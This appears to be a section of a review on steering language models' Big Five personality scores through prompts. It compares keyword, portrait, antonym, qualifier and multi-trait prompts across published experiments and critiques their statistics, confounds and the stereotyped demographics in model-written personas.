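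The design also makes a lower score hard to interpret. Paraphrasing can lose a telling detail or weaken a phrase, so the score may reflect the rewording rather than the change of author. Separating these effects would require GPT-4 to write portraits from the same keywords without being given GPT-3.5's. It would also require a second set of portraits from GPT-3.5, to show how much its own attempts vary.

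The original experiments do not test P²'s own keyword prompt. They also lack comparisons with a portrait written by a person, such as a psychologist or a novelist, and with a prompt of the same length that repeats or defines the trait without describing anyone. The same-length prompt is needed because the gain might come from having more words on the subject. Later studies fill some of these gaps.

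### Keywords against portraits on nine models

Li and colleagues compared portraits with keywords alone. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. They repeated it with a naive prompt, a keyword prompt, a portrait and a reversed portrait, for which GPT-4 described the opposite kind of person in matching sentences. The table gives the averages over the nine models.

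| Trait | No prompt | Naive | Keywords | Portrait | Reversed portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.51 | 4.51 | 3.98 | 4.59 | 1.86 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.11 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 4.59 | 2.13 |
| Extraversion | 3.15 | 3.02 | 4.57 | 4.61 | 1.64 |
| Agreeableness | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.40 | 4.53 | 2.00 |
| Neuroticism | 2.26 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 1.52 |

The keywords produced nearly all of the effect on three of the five traits. The portrait added 0.13 points on agreeableness, 0.04 on extraversion and nothing on conscientiousness. It added more on neuroticism (0.33) and openness (0.61). But on openness the keyword prompt had done worse than the single word "open", so most of the portrait's gain made up for that drop.

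The naive prompt seems useless for extraversion, even though it worked with GPT-3.5. Five of the nine models scored exactly 3.00 with a σ of 0 because they chose "neither agree nor disagree" for every extraversion item. These models were probably avoiding describing themselves, and the keywords and portraits got most of them to do so. Part of the gain from longer prompts may therefore come from getting models to answer the questions at all.

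Some of the averages also include answers that are weak evidence of personality. Llama 3 8B scored 3.50 on extraversion, with a σ of 1.94, under both the keywords and the portrait. The extraversion scale has five positively keyed and three negatively keyed items, so answering "strongly agree" to every item gives exactly this result. ChatGPT failed in a different way, as its neuroticism score fell from 2.88 to 2.00 when it received the portrait of a neurotic person.

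GPT-4 wrote all the portraits, so it was the only model prompted with its own text, and it had no clear advantage. It scored 5.00 on four traits and 4.50 on neuroticism. With GPT-4's text, Qwen-turbo scored 5.00 on all five traits, and Llama 3 70B scored 5.00 on four and 4.90 on openness. These scores are too close to the maximum to determine which pairing of writing model and target model is best, but they show that a portrait can be effective even if the target model didn't write it.

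Keywords and portraits had similar results when the model wrote answers to one scenario per trait. Two language models rated how well each answer fitted the trait, and the averages ranged from 4.61 to 5.00 for keywords and from 4.94 to 5.00 for portraits. GPT-4 wrote the portraits and was also one of the raters, so it may have favoured answers that echoed its own phrases.

### One adjective against a portrait

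Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, compared prompts containing a portrait with prompts built on a single adjective. Instead of a questionnaire, they gave four small open models about 90 situational questions per trait, with prompts for the high and low ends of the trait. The adjective prompt had the model imagine being, for example, an extraverted person, while the portrait prompt contained a description written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT also rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers added the ratings for the two ends, so the highest possible total is 10. The table shows how much higher or lower the total was with the portrait.

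| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +2.90 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.46 | −1.87 | +0.47 | −1.71 | +0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.70 | −1.80 | +0.18 | −1.63 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +2.59 | +0.98 | +1.79 | −1.04 | +0.40 |

On average across the traits, the portraits gave better results for Llama and Gemma and worse results for Qwen and Mistral. Results for openness improved on all four models, but results for agreeableness improved on none, although P² had succeeded with agreeableness on GPT-3.5.

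The gain on openness may be partly due to poor adjectives. The single-word prompt for the low end used "closed", which few people would use for a conventional person who likes routine, and "open" is ambiguous too. A portrait can make clear what the researcher means. It has little to clarify for "agreeable" and "disagreeable", which are ordinary words. This explanation would also fit the results of Li and colleagues for neuroticism, another trait with an awkward technical name, but not their results for openness, where the single word did well.

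Five human judges ranked Llama's answers to 200 of the questions, comparing five methods that included fine-tuning and changes to the model's internal activations. The portraits had an average rank of 2.32 and the single adjectives 2.79, where 1 is best. Most of the difference again came from openness and neuroticism, so a bias toward text resembling its own was not the only reason ChatGPT favored portraits on these two traits.

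### More detail without a portrait

If portraits helped only by adding more words on the subject, definitions should work as well. Samadi and Nixon (2026), in *Personalities at Play*, tested definitions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3. Their shortest prompt set all five traits at once, in phrases such as "high extraversion, low agreeableness". A longer one added a definition of each trait, and the longest also listed six narrower aspects of each. They tested all 32 combinations of high and low levels five times each.

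The short prompt alone worked very well. Across all three versions, the models' scores averaged 4.74 when the target was high and 1.71 when it was low. Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between high and low targets in standard deviations, was 7.94 for the short prompt, 8.65 with definitions and 8.44 with definitions and aspects. All three effects are very large, and the differences between them have little practical importance.

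Samadi and Nixon also report that a statistical test found no difference between the prompt types (*F* = 0.10). If that test pooled the high and low targets, it would have been unlikely to detect one, because a stronger prompt raises the high scores and lowers the low ones, and the changes cancel out in the average. The separate scores are more informative. For Claude, they show that definitions slightly weakened the effect. The average gap between high and low targets was 3.04 points with the short prompt and 2.75 with definitions.

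A likely reason is that these models already have the information in a definition of the Big Five. The experiment did not include portraits, and a description of a person might still add something that a definition does not. But a trait name with a level already brought these models close to the ends of the scale, so a portrait could do little to move their questionnaire scores further.

### A failure with sixteen traits

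*SAC* tested portraits in the style of P² on sixteen narrower traits, such as warmth, dutifulness and imagination, with poor results. The targeted trait fell in half of the 48 tests: 11 of 16 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 on GPT-4o. The paper concludes that a method designed for five broad traits does not carry over to a finer set.

The size of the failures suggests a different problem. Claude's warmth score fell from 4.90 to 2.30 after it received a portrait of a warm person, but a useless prompt should have left the score near where it started. With the portrait, Claude's scores on eight of the traits, including warmth, intellect and gregariousness, ended between 2.3 and 3.1, wherever they had started. High scores fell far, while gregariousness, which started at 3.00, hardly moved.

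Scores cluster near the middle like this when answers no longer depend on what the items say, for example when a respondent picks letters at random. This could have happened because of a fault in the prompt format or in how the answers were processed, or because the model stopped giving serious answers. The paper does not investigate the cause. Until someone does, these results are weak evidence that portraits fail for narrow traits, particularly since the portraits mostly worked on GPT-4o.

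### Stereotypes in model-written personas

A model that writes a portrait can add traits that nobody requested, as GPT-4 did to a mild degree in its two extraversion portraits. The extravert has a "vibrant personality" and is a memorable presence, while the introvert has "limited energy", is a "forgettable presence" and has trouble connecting with people. Psychologists do not regard introversion as a defect, but a model given this text has to play someone whom the text belittles. The instruction for GPT-4 to mirror the first portrait may have contributed, since reversing a flattering description tends to produce an unflattering one.

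*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), a study of personas for simulated surveys, found that persona descriptions became more positive and subjective as the model had to supply more details. The study measured tone with a program that counts positive and negative words. The most detailed personas often contained words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community". More model-written content also led to systematic bias in the simulations' results. For P², a similar tendency toward positive descriptions would make portraits of anxious or unfriendly people less accurate than portraits of kind and sociable ones.

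Demographic details are a more serious problem. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality test with 24 yes-or-no questions. The models had to describe the person behind each set, including their gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. This was repeated ten times. The test does not ask about race or religion, so the models had to supply these details themselves.

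The resulting populations were far from representative. GPT-4o made 99% of its personas white. GPT-3.5 made 91% of its personas female, while Llama 3.2 3B made all of its personas male, white and heterosexual. The average age was between 28 and 32, most personas lived in large American cities, and none was Muslim or Jewish. Gender varied so much between models that it cannot reflect anything in the answers.

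The researchers then changed the test answers to maximise psychoticism, a trait linked to aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to gender identity or sexual orientation, and they warn that such output could present minorities as disordered. The share of non-binary personas hardly changed with GPT-3.5, and Llama 3.1 70B made its personas male even more often.

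When the models retook the test in the role of the personas they had written, their scores closely matched the original ones. With neuroticism at its maximum of 6, the personas written by GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 5.91, while those by GPT-3.5 scored only 4.05. A persona can therefore be accurate in its traits and heavily stereotyped in everything else, and a questionnaire would detect only the accuracy of the traits. Some of that accuracy came from descriptions that restated test items. One persona "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which is almost word for word a test question.

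P² does not ask for demographic details, and GPT-4's extraversion portrait contains none. The risk is greater when a developer asks for a full character with a name, a job and a home town. A trait portrait might still trigger the same associations without stating them, and testing for this would require open-ended output.

Human checks catch only some of these problems. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write descriptions from a few hand-edited examples, and five students then judged 50 of them. A majority found 90% of the descriptions faithful to the trait and all of them free of bias. But the judges looked for discriminatory content in one description at a time, and GPT-4o's skew toward white personas is visible only when someone counts hundreds of them.

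## Inducing the low end of a trait with antonyms

To lower a trait, P² replaces the psychologists' adjectives with antonyms, which Jiang and colleagues generated with a language model. A prompt for introversion might begin with "quiet, reserved" instead of "talkative, outgoing". The target model then expands the antonyms into a portrait as usual.

The adjectives for the high end of a trait come from psychological research, but a model generated the antonyms for the low end, and Jiang and colleagues report no check that these antonyms belong to the intended trait. A poor antonym can do more harm in P² than in a plain keyword prompt, because the model builds a whole character around it.

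### "Quiet" or "not talkative"

The antonym "quiet" describes the low end of the scale more precisely than "not talkative" does. "Not talkative" excludes only the talkative end, so it fits an average person as well as a very silent one, whereas "quiet" also excludes the average person. If a model interprets "not talkative" as anything from 1 to 3 on a five-point scale, it may behave like a 3, and a prompt meant to produce an introvert will produce someone average.

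A negated instruction also has to mention the thing it forbids. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), Rana tested how well such instructions work, using 2,500 prompts that each have an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, not to use that word, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. When the word's original probability was below 0.2, it appeared in 5% of answers despite the ban. When the probability was at least 0.8, it appeared in 44%. The fitted curve is

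$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76P_0}}$$

where *P₀* is the word's probability without the ban.

If bans on traits behave like bans on words, they are least reliable where a model's default is strongest. Most chatbots score high on agreeableness without any prompt, so "not agreeable" would have to overcome that default. When word bans failed, mentioning the forbidden word made it more likely in 27% of cases, but more often the ban had too little effect.

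Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts that named a topic, banned a word and then continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The banned word was generally more likely just after the instruction than after the longest texts, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. The neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of having just mentioned the word.

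Neither study tested personality prompts or a leading model, so the better argument for "quiet" is still that its meaning is more specific. Some recent recipes for trait prompts both forbid the trait and demand the opposing behaviour. Lu and colleagues had a model write the negative instruction in each pair this way. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar recipe, but also requires describing the behaviour instead of naming the trait.

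### Opposites that mislead

An adjective can have several opposites. The opposite of "generous", one of the agreeableness keywords, could be "stingy" or "thrifty". In the paired adjectives that *LMLPA* (2024) uses to give models a personality, "stingy" indicates low agreeableness, but "thrifty" indicates high conscientiousness. A model that chose "thrifty" as the antonym would therefore produce a portrait of the wrong trait.

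The same list describes low extraversion with words such as "silent", "timid" and "inhibited". "Timid" means easily frightened, which is closer to neuroticism, while a silent person may be content. The two traits can also blur in a model's output. When *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) prompted a model to be low in extraversion, its sample posts mentioned depression medication and loud people who made the writer anxious.

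Other antonyms are insults. *LMLPA*'s opposites for agreeableness include "unkind", "selfish", "rude" and "unfair", while its words for low neuroticism, such as "relaxed" and "secure", are compliments. A prompt in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the harsher "extremely immoral, extremely dishonest". These words express disapproval of a person without explaining how that person behaves.

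Low agreeableness can be described in less negative terms. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) had a model write pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one from each end of a trait. When someone needs reassurance after a break-up, the agreeable person offers warmth, and the less agreeable one focuses on practical matters, "preferring logic over emotional comfort". The paper used these sentences to find personality features inside a model, but a prompt could describe low agreeableness in the same way.

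In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested how much the harsh words contribute. Teams of three agents, all running on the same model, wrote software together. One low-agreeableness prompt listed seven adjectives, beginning "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". A neutrally worded version described the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded" and sceptical of consensus. Another model sorted the agents' messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements. The table shows the share that were not acknowledgements, which is higher when the agents accept each other's contributions less often.

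| Model | No personality prompt | Harsh adjectives | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Disagreements made up about half of the messages from GPT-4o and Grok-3 with the harsh adjectives, and almost none with the neutral wording. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that loaded words inflate the apparent effect of low agreeableness, and that studies using them may partly measure how models react to negative language.

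However, the two prompts also differ in strength. Each harsh adjective came with "very", while a candid colleague is only mildly disagreeable. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the insults from the effect of asking for less of the trait.

### The vignette test

Jiang and colleagues' questionnaire results for P² cover only raised traits. The reversed portraits of Li and colleagues did lower scores, but GPT-4 wrote them by inverting finished portraits. For P²'s own antonym step, the evidence is a vignette test, in which GPT-3.5 wrote short essays about how it would respond to a situation. There was one scenario per trait, taken from the 2016 study by Kwantes and colleagues:

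- Openness: you have won a trip to anywhere in the world, with $5,000 to spend, and must choose a destination.
- Conscientiousness: you are working alone late at the office when you notice a strange smell and a haze that might be a gas leak.
- Extraversion: you arrive at a party full of strangers, and the friend who invited you is late.
- Agreeableness: your housemate has painted your room without asking, to use up leftover paint.
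- Neuroticism: a friend who usually answers emails promptly goes silent after you ask a personal question.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Half rated essays produced with P², and the other half rated essays produced with the searched words. For each scenario, the raters saw one essay with the trait raised, one with it lowered and a neutral one written without a personality prompt. Each person made ten judgements about whether an essay showed more or less of the trait than the neutral one. The success rate is the share of judgements that matched the intended direction.

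| Trait | Lowered, P² | Lowered, searched words | Raised, P² | Raised, searched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Extraversion | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Agreeableness | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Neuroticism | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

P² worked about as well for lowering traits as for raising them, with average success rates of 0.77 and 0.79. It was ahead of the searched words on all five lowered traits and four of the five raised ones. Most of the differences are small for a test of this size. With 50 raters, a rate near 0.5 has a standard error of

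$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.10. Among the lowered traits, P²'s lead is convincing only for openness, where it is more than four times its standard error. For agreeableness it is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence when there are five comparisons. The other three differences could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also do not explain how they used the searched words to lower a trait, so it is unclear what P² was competing against.

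P²'s result for low conscientiousness is 0.45, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The essay printed in the paper may explain this, because the prompt seems to have made the speaker more anxious but no less careful. The supposedly careless speaker looks for the source of the vapour, calls for help, warns colleagues and promises to "take responsibility for my own safety and evacuate the building myself". The essay differs from the conscientious one mainly in emotion, beginning with "fear and confusion" rather than "urgency and responsibility".

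The scenario is partly to blame, because even a very disorganised person would probably leave a building that might be filling with gas. An unpaid bill or a missed deadline would have been a better test of carelessness.

It is also unclear which essay the raters saw. In a short extract elsewhere in the paper, the low-conscientiousness speaker is "tempted to just ignore the situation", but that phrase does not occur in the full essay. None of the five low-end extracts appears word for word in the full essays, so GPT-3.5 must have written more than one version.

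Each success rate is based on a single essay. Fifty raters can judge fairly precisely how that essay comes across, but their ratings don't measure how often the method produces essays like it. If GPT-3.5 wrote both a careless and a responsible version, the success rate depends on which one went into the questionnaire.

### Do trained models resist unpleasant traits?

The low-agreeableness essay is oddly polite. Its speaker feels "angry and betrayed" about the paint and demands that the housemate redo the room, but plans to discuss it "in a respectful and non-confrontational manner". Fine-tuning for helpful and harmless replies may make it harder for a prompt to produce an unpleasant character.

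Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* with TRAIT, a benchmark of 8,000 multiple-choice items. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from two human questionnaires into everyday scenarios. Each scenario has four possible actions, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. TRAIT covers the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative outlook) and psychopathy (low empathy and high impulsivity).

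The researchers measured nine models without personality prompts. In a separate experiment, they gave four models prompts that explained each trait and assigned a high or low level of it. These four included the chat version of Llama 2, while the first group included the base version. The table shows how closely the answers matched the assigned level, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Assigned level | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
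|---|---|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy | 72.3 | 98.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 |
| High Machiavellianism | 98.7 | 97.3 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 100 | 92.7 | 65.0 | 89.0 |
| Low conscientiousness | 94.0 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 66.3 |
| Low openness | 99.0 | 73.0 | 46.7 | 93.3 |

Lee and colleagues' figures support the claim that some traits are harder to elicit by prompting than others, but not their stronger conclusion that certain traits, such as high psychopathy, cannot be elicited. GPT-4 scored 0 on psychopathy without a prompt and 72.3 with one, and GPT-3.5 came close to the maximum. GPT-4 also took on low agreeableness and Machiavellianism almost perfectly, although both are undesirable.

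Llama 2 Chat's lowest result was for low openness, which is harmless, so part of its difficulty probably came from a general weakness in following personality prompts. These four models are now obsolete, so the experiment can't show how much current models resist such prompts.

Training changes a model's default personality. Lee and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 with two further-trained versions and found that instruction tuning made it much more agreeable and much lower in the dark traits. Additional training on which of two replies is better made little difference. They did not prompt these versions to be unpleasant, so the comparison shows a shift in the default but not whether the models would resist such a prompt.

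For more recent models, the main evidence of resistance comes from playing fictional characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored the role-play, starting from 5, deducting points for behaviour that did not fit the character and adding a small bonus for longer dialogues. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

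Scores dropped most between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness seems harder for the models to portray than malice. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the highest penalties. The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In a scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits.

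Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but their evidence is indirect. They did not test any model before and after such training, and the penalties do not consistently rise as characters become less moral. Cruel villains received an average penalty of 3.33, slightly less than the 3.43 for loyal moral paragons. Deceitful characters may also just be harder to write, because what they say has to differ from what they want.

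Prompts for undesirable levels had large effects in other experiments. In the software teams of Keluskar and colleagues, the harsh adjectives changed how the agents communicated much more than prompts for high agreeableness did. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had eight models rate emotional situations, including how much attention and effort each one called for. Low conscientiousness changed the ratings more often than high conscientiousness did, and low agreeableness moved them furthest from human ratings.

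These results are compatible with resistance, because they measure how far a prompt shifts a model's personality, whereas Yi and colleagues measured how convincing the character was. A model that is agreeable by default has much more room to become less agreeable than more agreeable, so a strongly worded prompt can have a large effect without producing a believable character.

The older models that Caron and Srivastava tested had no instruction tuning. They reached scores below the tenth percentile of humans on all five traits, but had trouble scoring high on agreeableness instead. Giving the same antonym prompts to a base model and its fine-tuned version would test more directly whether training causes this difference.

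Such a test would also need to measure how realistic the portrayal is, not just the level of the trait. In one sample from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a model prompted for low agreeableness just wrote "I hate people" over and over, which is extreme but a poor portrait of a disagreeable person.

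## Setting the strength of traits and combining several

P² can raise or lower a trait, but it has no way to specify a level in between, such as a mild extravert rather than a strong one who is "talkative, outgoing, energetic". A slightly reserved tutor, or a simulated population with a realistic spread of personalities, needs a prompt that sets the strength of a trait as well as its direction, often for several traits at once. Researchers have tried setting the strength with qualifiers such as "a bit", a separate set of adjectives for each level, and numbers.

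### Adjectives with qualifiers

The method with qualifiers comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers started from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives in opposing pairs. A psychometrician added more to cover missing aspects of the traits, bringing the total to 104. Each pair has one adjective for the low end of a trait and one for the high end, such as "lazy" and "hardworking" for conscientiousness.

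The qualifiers come from the answer scales of questionnaires. Combined with a pair of adjectives, they give nine levels:

| Level | Wording for one extraversion pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | extremely silent |
| 2 | very silent |
| 3 | silent |
| 4 | a bit silent |
| 5 | neither silent nor talkative |
| 6 | a bit talkative |
| 7 | talkative |
| 8 | very talkative |
| 9 | extremely talkative |

Every adjective in the prompt gets the same qualifier. At level 4, the extraversion prompt begins "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and continues with adjectives such as "timid", "inactive", "unassertive" and "unadventurous". The prompt also includes an instruction to respond to match the description, and a short biography with unrelated details, such as a love of gardening. The researchers used 50 biographies, so each level produced a range of scores instead of a single one.

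Some of the adjectives for the low end of a trait are insults, such as "unintelligent" for openness and "dishonest" for agreeableness, so the problem with loaded words that Keluskar and colleagues found may affect these prompts too.

### One trait at a time

In the first experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues set one trait in each prompt and left out the other four. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts. Each of twelve instruction-tuned models answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire under every prompt, giving 675,000 answers per model. The models saw one item at a time, and the researchers recorded the answer option with the highest probability.

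They compared the requested levels with the measured scores in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation (*ρ*) measures how well the scores follow the order of the levels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other measure is the distance between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which can be at most 4 points.

The average rank correlation was at least 0.80 for eleven of the twelve models and about 0.75 for the other, Llama 2-Chat 7B. How far the scores moved varied much more between models. Scores for Google's Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.67 points on average, nearly the whole scale, but those for Mistral 7B Instruct moved by only 0.78. Mistral's correlation on extraversion was 0.80, yet its median score rose only from 2.32 to 3.10, so even the "extremely" extraverted version was close to the middle of the scale.

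A correlation of 0.80 doesn't show that a model distinguishes nine levels either. Suppose a model ignored the qualifiers and reacted only to the adjectives. Levels 1 to 4 would then all have the same effect, and so would levels 6 to 9. If the scores in these two groups and at level 5 did not overlap, but varied at random within each group, the correlation would be

$$\rho = \frac{1-\left[2\left(\frac{4}{9}\right)^3+\left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^3\right]}{\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^2}} \approx 0.83$$

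The numerator is the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the three groups, and the denominator corrects for ties among the requested levels. With no variation within the groups, the correlation would rise to 0.91, the most that a model ignoring the qualifiers could reach. Flan-PaLM 540B (0.94 to 0.97, depending on the trait) and GPT-4o (0.96 to 0.98) exceed this limit, so they must have responded to the qualifiers. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the correlations are weak evidence that the model responded to anything beyond the requested direction.

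### All five traits at once

In the second experiment, each prompt set all five traits, each to level 1 or level 9. Combining the 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles with the 50 biographies gave 1,600 prompts. For each trait, the researchers compared the median scores of the 800 prompts that set it low and the 800 that set it high. The table shows the difference between the two medians, averaged over the five traits.

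| Model | One trait at a time | All five at once |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.01 | 0.62 |

Control weakened in every model when the prompt set all five traits, most of all in Flan-PaLM 8B. That model's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set agreeableness alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. Control weakened least for extraversion, whose score still moved by 3.42 points in GPT-4o mini, compared with 1.40 to 1.59 for the other traits.

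Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the differences between models to size, since a larger model can attend to more information in a long prompt. That fits the Flan-PaLM family, but Llama 2-Chat 70B did much worse than the smaller Flan-PaLM 62B.

The traits may also interfere with each other. Some of the 32 profiles combine "extremely unkind" (low agreeableness) with "extremely patient" (low neuroticism), and few real people fit both descriptions. When prompts asked for extremely low neuroticism, Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism score of 1.70 if they set that trait alone, but 3.79 if they set it together with the other traits. Each of the other traits was at its low end in half of the combined prompts, and a speaker who is extremely lazy, unkind or timid may seem troubled even if the prompt also describes them as calm.

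This kind of interference would shrink the distances even if the model interpreted every adjective correctly. The other adjectives can barely raise a trait score that is already close to 5, but they can lower it.

Later models did better when Samadi and Nixon also set all five traits to high or low at once. Scores for high and low targets differed by about 3 points on average across their four models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a different questionnaire and different wording, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. They also tested only the two ends of each trait, so their results give little evidence about combining intermediate levels.

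### When other traits move too

A prompt for one trait can also change the others. For example, the naive prompt for openness raised GPT-3.5's conscientiousness more than its openness. The naive prompts for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion also produced higher agreeableness scores (between 4.58 and 4.75) than "You are an agreeable person" did (about 4.5).

The next table shows how much each P² prompt changed GPT-3.5's scores on all five traits from the neutral baseline, calculated from the full results of Jiang and colleagues. Each row is one prompt, with the targeted trait in bold.

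| Prompt for | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **+1.04** | −0.33 | −0.08 | +0.67 | −1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | **+1.09** | −0.92 | +0.71 | −1.37 |
| Extraversion | +0.08 | +0.71 | **+0.58** | +0.71 | −1.54 |
| Agreeableness | +0.21 | +0.92 | −0.58 | **+1.42** | −1.41 |
| Neuroticism | +0.04 | +0.05 | −1.14 | +0.34 | **+0.63** |

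The extraversion prompt cut neuroticism from 3.12 to 1.58, a far larger change than it made to extraversion. A change in the model's tendency to agree with items cannot explain this, because both scales consist mostly of positively keyed items, so their scores would have moved in the same direction.

P² still targeted traits more precisely than the shorter prompts. On average, it raised the targeted trait by 0.95 and moved the other traits by 0.65, up or down. The naive prompt's figures were 0.58 and 0.82, so it changed the other traits more than the targeted one. The figures for the searched words were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.78. P²'s advantage is clearer here than in its scores on the targeted traits, which were often close to those of the naive prompt.

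As with the naive prompts, much of the off-target change is common to all the P² prompts. Four of the five lowered neuroticism by at least a point, and all five raised agreeableness. Comparing each prompt with the other four removes what they have in common:

| Trait | Score under its own prompt | Average under the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.54 | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.92 | 4.17 | 0.75 |
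| Extraversion | 4.58 | 3.32 | 1.26 |
| Agreeableness | 5.00 | 4.19 | 0.81 |
| Neuroticism | 3.75 | 1.79 | 1.96 |

By this measure, neuroticism responded most strongly to its own prompt, although it had one of the smallest gains over the baseline. The other portraits may imply calm, which would exaggerate the difference. But every trait was highest under its own prompt, which was not true of the naive prompts.

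Alpaca 7B also did not always score highest on a trait under the prompt for that trait. With P², its extraversion score was 4.25 under the extraversion prompt, but 4.33 under both the openness and neuroticism prompts and 4.46 under the conscientiousness prompt. Openness was highest under the extraversion prompt, and conscientiousness was highest under the agreeableness prompt. The openness and extraversion prompts produced almost the same personality, with no trait score differing by more than 0.16. Jiang and colleagues conclude that small models are generally unable to separate the traits.

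The prompts with qualifiers seem to have caused less spillover. On a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, Serapio-García and colleagues found that the median openness score stayed near 3.00 while they moved each of the other traits through its nine levels. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed most when other traits were targeted, but less than when they were the target themselves. Part of the difference arises because all nine levels contain a description of a person, so any effect of merely having one is the same at every level.

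### Spillover and human correlations

Some spillover is realistic because the Big Five are weakly correlated in people. A population of simulated extraverts who matched everyone else on the other four traits would be less lifelike than one with small differences. A model could have learned these correlations from human text.

The changes in GPT-3.5 do not fit that explanation well. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that openness correlates with extraversion at 0.43 and with neuroticism at −0.17 in people, but at 0.94 and −0.96 in its experiments on language models. If the traits vary about equally between people, the human correlations predict that someone 1.04 points above average in openness will be about 0.45 above average in extraversion and 0.18 below average in neuroticism. The P² openness prompt raised openness by 1.04, but it left extraversion almost unchanged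 and lowered neuroticism by 1.00, far more than predicted.

Whether spillover is a fault also depends on the purpose. A researcher simulating a population would want the traits to correlate as strongly as they do in people. A company that wants a livelier assistant would not want it to become less careful, even if that combination is common in people. Either could use a prompt that states a level for every trait instead of just one, although the experiment with all five traits suggests that this weakens control over each.

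### Five levels for sixteen traits

*SAC*, the study in which P² failed on sixteen narrower traits, proposes replacing it with a method that gives each trait five levels, each described by different adjectives. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", level 3 is "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive", and level 5 begins "extremely warm". The scale runs from a little warmth to a great deal, so it has no setting for a cold person. The nine levels used by Serapio-García and colleagues do include one, because they run from one extreme of a trait to its opposite.

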